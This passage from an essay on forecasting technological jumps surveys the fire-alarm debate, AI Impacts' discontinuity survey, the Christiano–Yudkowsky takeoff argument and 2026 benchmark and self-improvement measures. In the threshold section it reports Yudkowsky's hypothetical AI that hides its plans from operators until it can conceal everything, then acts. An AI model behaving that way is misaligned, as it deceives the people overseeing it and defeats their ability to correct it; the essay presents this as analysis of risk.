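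In his account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He thinks evidence about AGI will never work like this because someone will always be able to dispute it. When a computer does something that people thought would need general intelligence, they learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than it looked. He thinks that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned something about chess. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* makes a similar point about later milestones, including Go and the creation of art. Some people had named each as a sign that AGI was imminent, but AI passed them without general agreement that AGI was near.

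The stories of Wright and Fermi also support the claim that even the leading builders cannot feel how close they are. People say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and they feel the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. The difficulty of current work is no guide either, because tools improve. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could match it in a week, the most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always work on what is hard with current tools, so their work never starts to feel easy.

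He also describes a panel of prominent AI researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best results were then between 50 and 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, still below 80% but much closer to it.

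Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group, asked about "every task" instead, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that people were making up numbers. A commenter suggested a milder explanation, that the first group may have pushed its answer later to stay consistent, because it had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations. Someone familiar with the survey's details supported this explanation.

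### Does a wrong forecast show bad judgement?

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away comes from his own recollection seven years later, Rutherford was not discussing fission, and Fermi's doubt about a chain reaction lasted only until the first experiments. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi, a year after expressing that doubt, thought useful power from fission was fifty years away, but he admits that he has lost the source.

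Even accurate quotations would be weaker evidence than they seem. Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, even just before the 1. Similarly, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a sensible forecaster will say "fifty years" every year until it arrives. The chance that it arrives within two years of any given forecast is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. So about one such forecast in 25 will look as bad as Wilbur's, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

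The die is a fair model of progress when researchers can't tell how much searching is left, as was mostly true of the search for better superconductors. It doesn't fit the last year of the Chicago pile, when Fermi could measure how far the neutron multiplication factor was from 1. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew what was coming three months ahead, but says confident forecasts of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. Compton's committee, which in 1941 expected bombs in three or four years, and von Neumann's, which looked about six years ahead, both did better than that. Both were advising governments that then paid for the work, so their forecasts were partly plans. Yudkowsky's claim holds up better for people outside such projects, since the public had no comparable forecast of the bomb.

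### Grace's reply

In her reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) agrees that no single event will settle the question of AI risk, but denies that people need one. Fire alarms don't reliably overcome embarrassment even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She guesses that alarms mostly help by waking people or reaching those who haven't seen the smoke, and by giving people an excuse to leave other than fear, such as the noise or an order from the authorities.

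She argues that people usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange. For example, one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She cites the ozone layer as a case of this. A few scientists worried first, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their theory in 1976, and bans on ozone-depleting chemicals followed. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew against opposition until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Neither case had a moment when everybody suddenly agreed.

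Grace thinks embarrassment does make people too slow to react, so she recommends correcting for it and building alarms deliberately, for example by agreeing in advance what to do at a given point. She is less sure than Yudkowsky that the smoke experiment shows a bias in groups, because people in the experiment said they had not thought the smoke was a fire, and groups may sometimes be right to calm a nervous individual.

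The disagreement is about whether evidence will accumulate in public while there is still time to act. The ozone and DNA debates lasted years and were largely public, but governments hid the evidence about the atomic bomb once it became strong. Grace's gradual exchange depends on people being able to see early signs of danger.

### Forecasts people remember because they failed

Newcomb is famous for being wrong eight weeks before the event, but hardly anyone remembers J. Elfreth Watkins, whom an American newspaper called a distinguished mechanical expert in August 1891. According to *War and Aerial Ships*, Watkins believed that experiments had disproved the old idea that air is too thin for a propeller, and that a flying machine's speed would depend simply on the propeller's size and how fast it turned. Wang's *Technological predictions* collects other early forecasts that turned out well,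 such as video calls (1940) and newspapers delivered electronically to a machine in the home (1938).

A different list of predictions can support the opposite conclusion. *The Perils of Prediction* argues that lists of timid experts leave out a larger group of people who promised too much. It cites a forecast from 1900 that electric ships would cross the Atlantic in two days. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, gathered confident, dated forecasts made since 1940 and found that most of the technologies came late or not at all. He concludes that people constantly underestimate how long hard technology takes, whereas Yudkowsky's examples suggest that they overestimate it.

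A contributor to *Futurism's Track Record* points out that researchers must choose past predictions systematically, or they will study only the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong. A fair sample would need a rule fixed in advance, such as every forecast in certain magazines over certain years, and would have to include forecasts that nothing would change. Each forecast would need a date and a claim clear enough to judge, unlike Bush's "very long time." To test Yudkowsky's claim about builders, the sample would also have to record what each forecaster knew and cover inventions that took fifty years as well as those that took two.

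Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, is the closest there is to a study of this kind for the jumps in this history. It compared forecasts Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change, so neither Newcomb's caution nor Watkins's optimism was the better habit. People were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

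Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967 for the last third of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Those were also fields where engineers could follow steady, measured improvement, such as the falling cost of transistors.

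## What do the two sides of the AI debate take from this record?

People who expect AI to advance gradually and people who expect a sudden leap mostly accept the same history of technology, but they disagree about what it implies for AI. Much of their argument goes back to two pieces published on 24 February 2018. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced a collection of reasons to expect a jump near the development of AGI. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because so many thoughtful people expected a jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would probably be gradual.

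### A base rate that went up

Grace's collection, hosted by AI Impacts, starts with the base rate of jumps across technologies, leaving aside anything special about AI. AI Impacts called this rate "extremely low" when its researchers had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Two years later, after the survey of 38 trends was finished, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

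She gave two reasons for changing her mind. Many early suggestions had turned out not to be jumps, and she had taken this as evidence that few existed. After better suggestions arrived and the researchers found jumps where they weren't looking for any, she decided that they had been bad at searching. The more systematic calculations also found many departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye, though she is less sure that these matter.

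The two statements also conflict less than they seem to, because "common" can mean several things. The survey gives three rates for large robust discontinuities, and they lead to very different expectations about AI.

| Rate in the survey | Figure | What it would imply for one measure of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per year | 0.1% | About a 2% chance of a jump in the next 20 years |
| Trends with at least one jump | 32% | Up to about one chance in three of a jump at some point in a long history |
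| Share of all progress that came in jumps | 14% | About a 14% chance that the measure passes any particular level in a jump |

The yearly rate is the right figure for estimating whether a jump will happen next year. For concerns about when AI will gain a particular dangerous ability, the share of progress is the right figure, because a big jump is more likely than a small step to carry a measure past any given point. All three figures are upper bounds, given how the researchers chose the trends.

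Measuring discontinuities in calendar years causes a further problem, as it did with image recognition. On a metric that doubles every year, a 100-year jump would multiply the value by about 10³⁰. A field that moves this fast could make alarming leaps without any of them reaching 100 years, so a low rate of such jumps is not very reassuring about AI.

### Is AI a special case?

AI Impacts went on to list eleven arguments that AI differs from other technologies, and answered each. One is that once developers have a human-level system, they can run many copies of it, so the total amount of intelligence in the world might jump. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On this view, copying can magnify a jump that has already happened but can't cause one.

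Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, which somebody will find all at once. Others reply that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. A third argument is that machines could suddenly become far more valuable when they overtake people. But people differ widely in skill, and a machine's advantage would vary from task to task, so machines may not overtake people at a single moment.

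The survey weakens AI Impacts' reply to one argument for expecting jumps. The argument is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety might then jump. AI Impacts answered that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of technology replaces another, and since large jumps are rare, this can't cause them often. But the four large jumps in Atlantic crossing speed happened this way, because each new technology was already far faster than the record by the time it could make the crossing.

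AI Impacts' other answer is stronger. People can usually combine a new technology with the old one before it is good enough to take over, as drivers already do with computer navigation. Before 1858, news from Europe reached New York partly by ship and partly by land telegraph. The answer fails where people can't combine the two, as with reaction time, since a car's computer may react much faster than a person but can't make a human driver react faster.

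### The slightly worse version

Christiano argues that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a slightly worse version is easier to make. He thinks the weaker systems will still be useful enough to change the world, so he expects them to transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrive.

Christiano forecasts that world output should double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year. The essay also presents British output as a long smooth exponential on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to see.

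Christiano expects precursors mainly because investors who expect large profits will fund the intermediate steps. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train a weaker one that could transform the world. For the same reason, he thinks qualities that many people work hard to improve should improve smoothly, while neglected ones may jump once someone pays attention to them.

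The survey offers some support, since product features jumped far more often than measures of how well a product does its main job. But it included only six performance measures, and the researchers did not measure how much effort went into improving anything. They also seem to have counted transatlantic speed as a feature, because no other category's count is high enough to include its large jumps. Shipping lines competed for the fastest crossing, so that measure was hardly neglected.

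The ten large robust jumps are a harder test. Three of them fit Christiano's view well, because few people were trying to build the largest possible ship, the longest possible bridge or the gun that could fire shells the highest. A fourth, the Pyramid of Djoser, is hard to classify because it's unclear what its builders were aiming for. The other six were in measures that people cared about a great deal: the speed of travel, news and weapons across the Atlantic, the power of explosives, and the temperature at which materials superconduct.

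In most of these six cases, a slightly worse version existed. Short sea cables, wartime aircraft and the V-2 were all useful somewhere before anything of their kind could cross the Atlantic, as Christiano would expect. But a cable that stopped halfway across the Atlantic would have been useless for getting news from Europe. The gradual improvement is easy to see in the technology and in its total effect on the world, but it can't be seen in the record that jumped.

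Christiano also responds to the example of the aeroplane, which his opponents often raise. The Wright brothers' machine had to get much better before it mattered, and as it improved, aviation became an industry. He thinks so few people were working on flight in 1903 partly because it wasn't yet worth much. An objector replied that this depends on how one defines the field, and after any surprise somebody can define it narrowly enough to make it look neglected. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but plenty were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

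Nuclear weapons fit Christiano's view least well. Spending half the money six months earlier would not have produced half a bomb, because a bomb needs a critical mass. Christiano can point out that explosive power per dollar, the measure closest to economic value, shows no clear jump. But the United States government paid about $1.89 billion for a weapon with no working predecessor, the kind of investment he expects to be rare.

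### Just below and just above the threshold

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in writing in September 2021, and the two then debated it at length. He accepts that powerful technologies nearly always have precursors, but objects that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the effect. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also cites AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It impressed specialists, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes.

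Yudkowsky's clearest case is the nuclear pile. Christiano had argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't work like this, and pointed to the pile's multiplication factor, k. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 rounds of fission. If k is 1.001, there are about 22 million. A 0.2% change in k makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that keeps growing.

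This is also a reply to AI Impacts, which had argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if there were a quantitative model of the loop that predicted very fast growth. Physicists had such a model for the pile, but in 2018 the researchers knew of none for AI that convinced them.

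Yudkowsky says that an almost critical pile existed one hour before the first critical one. That is fair as a remark about output, but Fermi's plot had given close to the right height for criticality about a week earlier. Reaching criticality was also harmless, and the first bomb was still more than two and a half years away. The example shows that a tiny change in design can have a huge effect on behaviour, but not that the effect must arrive without warning or do its damage at once.

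The warning depended on knowing the formula and the critical value, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody has an equivalent for AI. He doesn't claim to know the threshold either, and describes his scenarios as examples of what Christiano's premises don't rule out. He imagines an AI that wants to hide its plans from its operators. If it expects to conceal only 95% of what it is doing, it does nothing, because it would be caught. Once it is confident of concealing everything, it acts. Its ability to hide may have grown smoothly, but the operators see good behaviour until it acts.

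Christiano's side has a good answer to the charge that it explains everything too easily, because it makes a prediction that could prove false: world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano also offered to bet on almost any question where the two views differ, and complained that Yudkowsky wouldn't name the forecasts he was willing to make. When a commenter suggested that a new algorithm could suddenly make a type of problem a hundred times faster to solve, Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact. He said that even one would change his view a bit, and that he would change it a lot if they were common.

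### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important example comes from outside the history of technology. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and diverged recently by evolution's standards, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not come close. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change to a mind can vastly widen the range of things it can do, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

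Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. A breeder who wanted animals that could do science would have produced weak scientists first, and AI developers are trying to make their systems useful from the start. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds two reasons why evolution might have missed something as valuable as intelligence. Natural selection doesn't favor skills for their value to an animal's distant descendants. Intelligence also helps a whole group far more than it helps any one member, and selection acts mainly on individuals.

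AI Impacts also argues that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individual brains than to language, which lets a group accumulate discoveries. It adds that if enlarging a system brings outsized gains, developers should already have made their systems very large by the time they reach any given level of ability, so no easy improvement would be left for the end.

The record has counterexamples to that last point. Some builders could have built larger but didn't until one of them decided to, as with the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Whether AI resembles these cases depends on how close developers already are to building the largest systems they can.

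Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that why evolution found human intelligence matters less than the fact that such intelligence was possible. If a few changes to a chimpanzee's brain can produce a mind that learns almost anything, then such a design exists, whatever the process that finds it optimizes for. Christiano can grant this and still expect AI developers to find weaker general systems first. Their remaining disagreement is about whether those systems would stay weak for years or for days, and no technological record in the survey can settle that.

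### Can a historian always find a smooth curve?

In 2022, Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, described four patterns he had noticed around major advances but had not rigorously checked.

He wrote that first versions are almost always terrible because their builders sacrifice everything else to reach the goal. The 1919 flight barely succeeded, in a bomber that its builders had modified to fly farther, which made it less useful as a bomber. Progress often speeds up afterwards as others fix the obvious faults. It has often been speeding up beforehand too, sometimes so much that a suspected jump disappeared when the researchers calculated its size. Experts usually disagree about which methods will work until somebody succeeds.

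If AI follows these patterns, its first dangerous abilities will be clumsy, and people will have some time to respond. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the pattern of terrible first versions. Korzekwa's explanation is that the bomb's makers were working fast and in secret with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He contrasts this with the first laser, which wasn't very useful, even though lasers had at least as large an advantage over other lights as nuclear weapons had over other explosives. Physicists could build a laser cheaply and improve it later, while the uranium in a single bomb cost, by his rough estimate, about a billion dollars. By this reasoning, an AI project is more likely to skip the clumsy stage if each attempt is very expensive.

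The main objection to Korzekwa's patterns is that anyone can find a pattern by choosing the technology, the measure and the period, and Sempere faced the same objection. One critic illustrated it by citing the Wright brothers as proof that experts are too timid and the absence of flying cars as proof that they are too bold. The critic added that if humanity survived a sudden AI takeover, some blogger would later plot each generation of the AI's self-improvement and conclude that every step had been modest. The critic thought physical facts were a better guide than trends. For instance, measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy a nucleus might release, something no record of past explosives could show.

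Other critics of Christiano make a similar point about Go, a board game that was much harder for computers than chess. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Someone inside DeepMind who plotted its strength each month would have seen a smooth curve, but people outside the company saw half a century of weak programs followed by AlphaGo.

Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law, and he thought that the way nuclear weapons broke the pattern should make people more worried about AGI. Despite the objection, a fair test is still possible with curves that somebody picked before the event, such as Fermi's ratio. These are much stronger evidence than curves found in the archives afterwards, but the survey has few of them because its researchers chose almost all of their measures after the fact.

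### Jumps, speed and calendar time

People on both sides use "discontinuous", "fast" and "soon" almost interchangeably, but a break in trend, fast progress and an early arrival are different things.

The atomic bomb was a very large discontinuity that came within four years of the American government's first serious forecast, while the faster growth in book production after the printing press took place over centuries.

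Whether AI progress breaks with trend and how long it takes matter for different kinds of preparation. A break with trend makes it easier for one company or government to get so far ahead that nobody else can stop it, which AI Impacts regards as one of the main reasons to care about jumps. Calendar time determines whether laws and institutions can react. Passing a law takes months or years, so even a smooth trend would be too fast for lawmakers if it ran its course in a few weeks.

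A jump could serve as a warning if it came before AI was able to do serious harm. Steady progress over many years might not alarm anyone, because people would get used to each change. But if AI improves gradually, people can use weaker systems to help study and control stronger ones.

Christiano expects his "slow" takeoff to last only a few years, with the world changing very quickly throughout, and warns that people could easily fail to respond properly if they haven't prepared. Several readers told him the name was misleading because they pictured robots living alongside people for decades. The two sides are therefore closer on how long takeoff will take than their labels suggest. They differ more about whether the world will already be obviously transformed when the most dangerous systems arrive.

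### Smooth growth as a false comfort

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, took a much more gradual view in 2025. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but only over decades, because people and organisations need a long time to learn to use it. This is a claim about adoption, so a sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory wouldn't refute it, just as factories would still have needed rebuilding after the invention of a much better motor.

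Yudkowsky had already agreed with a good part of this in 2021, but drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that regulation and bureaucracy hold back nearly every useful technology. He says researchers can design a vaccine in a day, and approval then takes most of the time. So he expects world output to keep growing at about its usual rate, with no four-year doubling, until an AI appears that doesn't need anyone's permission to act. If he is right, smooth economic growth is no evidence of safety, because growth would stay smooth until such an AI appeared.

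The atomic bomb is a problem for anyone who expects slow adoption to delay AI's effects. Most of the inventions in the survey had to spread before they mattered much, and penicillin went unused as an injected drug for about a decade. The bomb, however, needed only one government and two aircraft to have a large effect. Electricity is a better model for an AI that works only when millions of firms buy it and reorganise around it, while the bomb is a better model for an AI that a single group could use to do great harm.

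## How much notice might an AI threshold give, and in which measurements?

The trends that observers could have watched before past jumps have counterparts in AI. General scores for the best available model are record trends. On individual tests where people still do better, AI is the rival technology, so its scores are a rival trend. AI's help with AI research is the best candidate for an enabling trend, because it could speed up everything else.

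### Two general scores

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024. Epoch has since put the rate at 14 to 15 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year.

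The index therefore shows one lasting change in growth rate and no sudden jump. It could hardly show a discontinuity like those in the AI Impacts survey, because getting even ten years ahead of the trend would take a jump of about 140 points, more than three times the gain since GPT-4.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Length is counted as the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

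METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are nearer four months. If the trend continues from Mythos, models would reach a horizon of one working month, about 170 hours, in about January 2027 at the faster rate and about May at the slower one. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can't use them to check either forecast.

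### Scores that rose from almost nothing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A different set-up, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks, raised Astra's score to 99.9% on the same day.

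There was no earlier trend to extrapolate in March. By late July there were two scores, and the forecast depended on how one extrapolated from them. A straight line through the percentages reaches about 40% by 3 September. Another method treats the score as a chance of success and extrapolates the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds grew about 86-fold between March and 24 July, or roughly threefold a month. At that pace the score would have been between 60 and 66% on 3 September, depending on which day in March one starts from. This is close to the real result, but it was calculated afterwards from two points, and nobody in July had a strong reason to prefer the odds.

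The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose almost as far over a longer period. It was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had scored 97.6%. In the meantime, Epoch, which runs the test, had corrected it and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

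The general index stayed close to its trend while these scores rose sharply. We would expect this from a test whose problems are all about equally hard, because models fail nearly all of them until they reach the necessary level and solve most of them soon afterwards. That level is a threshold, like the width of the Atlantic, but nobody measured it in advance. Chess ratings, which rose smoothly, have no such threshold because a weak program can always play other weak programs.

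The history of earlier tests was a better warning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach top scores within months on tests designed to last for years. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the top score fifteen months later. Anyone who knew this history could have expected a model to beat ARC-AGI-3 quickly, without knowing which one.

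Hacking tests are stronger evidence of surprise because there was already a trend to compare new results with. The UK government's AI Security Institute said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two 2026 models had "substantially exceeded" its trends. Two results above a trend line can't show whether the trend has jumped once or started to rise faster. In May, Todd looked at the same period in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that an acceleration might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

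### How scoring can create or hide a jump

Researchers had already argued over whether such leaps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. One example was arithmetic, where OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached a certain size.

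Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent leaps often came from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the sudden rise became gradual. They also produced apparent leaps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

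If an answer has ten parts and a model has the same chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who looks only at complete answers sees almost no progress until the model is already right about 70% of the time on each part. Accuracy on each part, shown in the first column, would have given earlier notice.

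The leap in the second column is still real, because a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer. Averages can also hide a leap that matters. The ECI, for example, stayed on its trend when ARC-AGI-3 rose. For a finer measure to give warning, researchers need to choose it before the leap.

### An illustration of feedback

If AI speeds up AI research, each advance may speed up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). The following example is hypothetical and uses the same arithmetic as neutron multiplication in Fermi's pile.

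Suppose each unit of progress improves AI's research ability enough to produce r more units, each of which has the same effect. Then r corresponds to the pile's k, and if r is below 1, one unit of progress from other sources leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) units.

When r is 0.5, the total is 2, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. How much notice the doubling gives depends on how r grows.

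| Years before r reaches 1 | r, rising by 0.1 a year | Total progress | r, doubling every year | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 1 | no limit |

Observers see progress double five years before the threshold in the slow case and one year before it in the fast case.

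An observer who could measure r itself would have more notice even in the fast case, because r doubles every year from the start. But three years before the threshold, r makes progress only 14% faster. If the observer's measurement of the total rate of progress could be wrong by 10% either way, r could be anything from about 0.03 to 0.2. Assuming r doubles every year, the threshold would then be two to five years away.

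### What the illustration leaves out

The formula treats every round of improvement as instant. In practice a company must train, test and deploy each new model before it can help with the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay, and the fact that further improvements get harder to find. His version of r is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below.

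In this model, crossing the threshold may not be noticeable. If R is 1.1 and a development cycle takes half a year, the effect of a small gain can't double in less than about 3.6 years, however much research the company does. If R is 2, it can double in half a year. Progress can also be fast with R below 1 if a company spends heavily on research. So Burtsev thinks a steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying progress.

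The process can also stop. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises a little above 1 but falls back well before AI reaches his marker for human-level ability, because new ideas become harder to find. AI still reaches the marker in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. Burtsev chose the settings to show different kinds of behaviour and doesn't offer them as forecasts.

Bottlenecks are another omission. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but even making it a thousand times cheaper doesn't quite double efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls on the part AI can't improve. Good training data and computing power for experiments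 could also be in short supply.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones, which stand for the easier improvements. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of how hard the remaining improvements are to find. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that each 1% took people roughly 16 hours. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly tuned version, and they made only small contributions.

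### Estimating r from staff surveys

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. The product serves as r, so acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first link is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The second link is how much AI ability rises when algorithms improve, estimated at 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement. The third is how much research effort each extra ECI point adds, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

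They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that they work four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which makes r about 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that speeding up researchers raises total research effort by less, because researchers are only one of its ingredients. Repeating the calculation for different survey answers shows how much this matters:

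| Reported speed-up of researchers | r if research effort rises equally | r if experiments matter as much as researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The first two rows show the two ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. People are poor judges of their own speed, and a 2025 METR trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

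The other links are doubtful too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is above 15%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. Two of them, in notes published by METR (2026), call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

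### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of how much AI contributes to its research, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely alone. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and no work had reached AL5.

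Two figures can't determine the shape of a trend. If the share of work Claude leads keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach half in about February 2027. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, it will reach half by about October 2026.

The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if people spend as long checking its work as they would have spent doing it themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risk.

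Other evidence from the summer pointed towards slower change. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as the point at which AI lets it make two years' progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in its August risk report that its models had not reached that point. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

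### The speed-up that METR found

Anthropic invited METR to check its August claim, and METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. Its report, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez says METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. More computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started it but not kept it going for a year.

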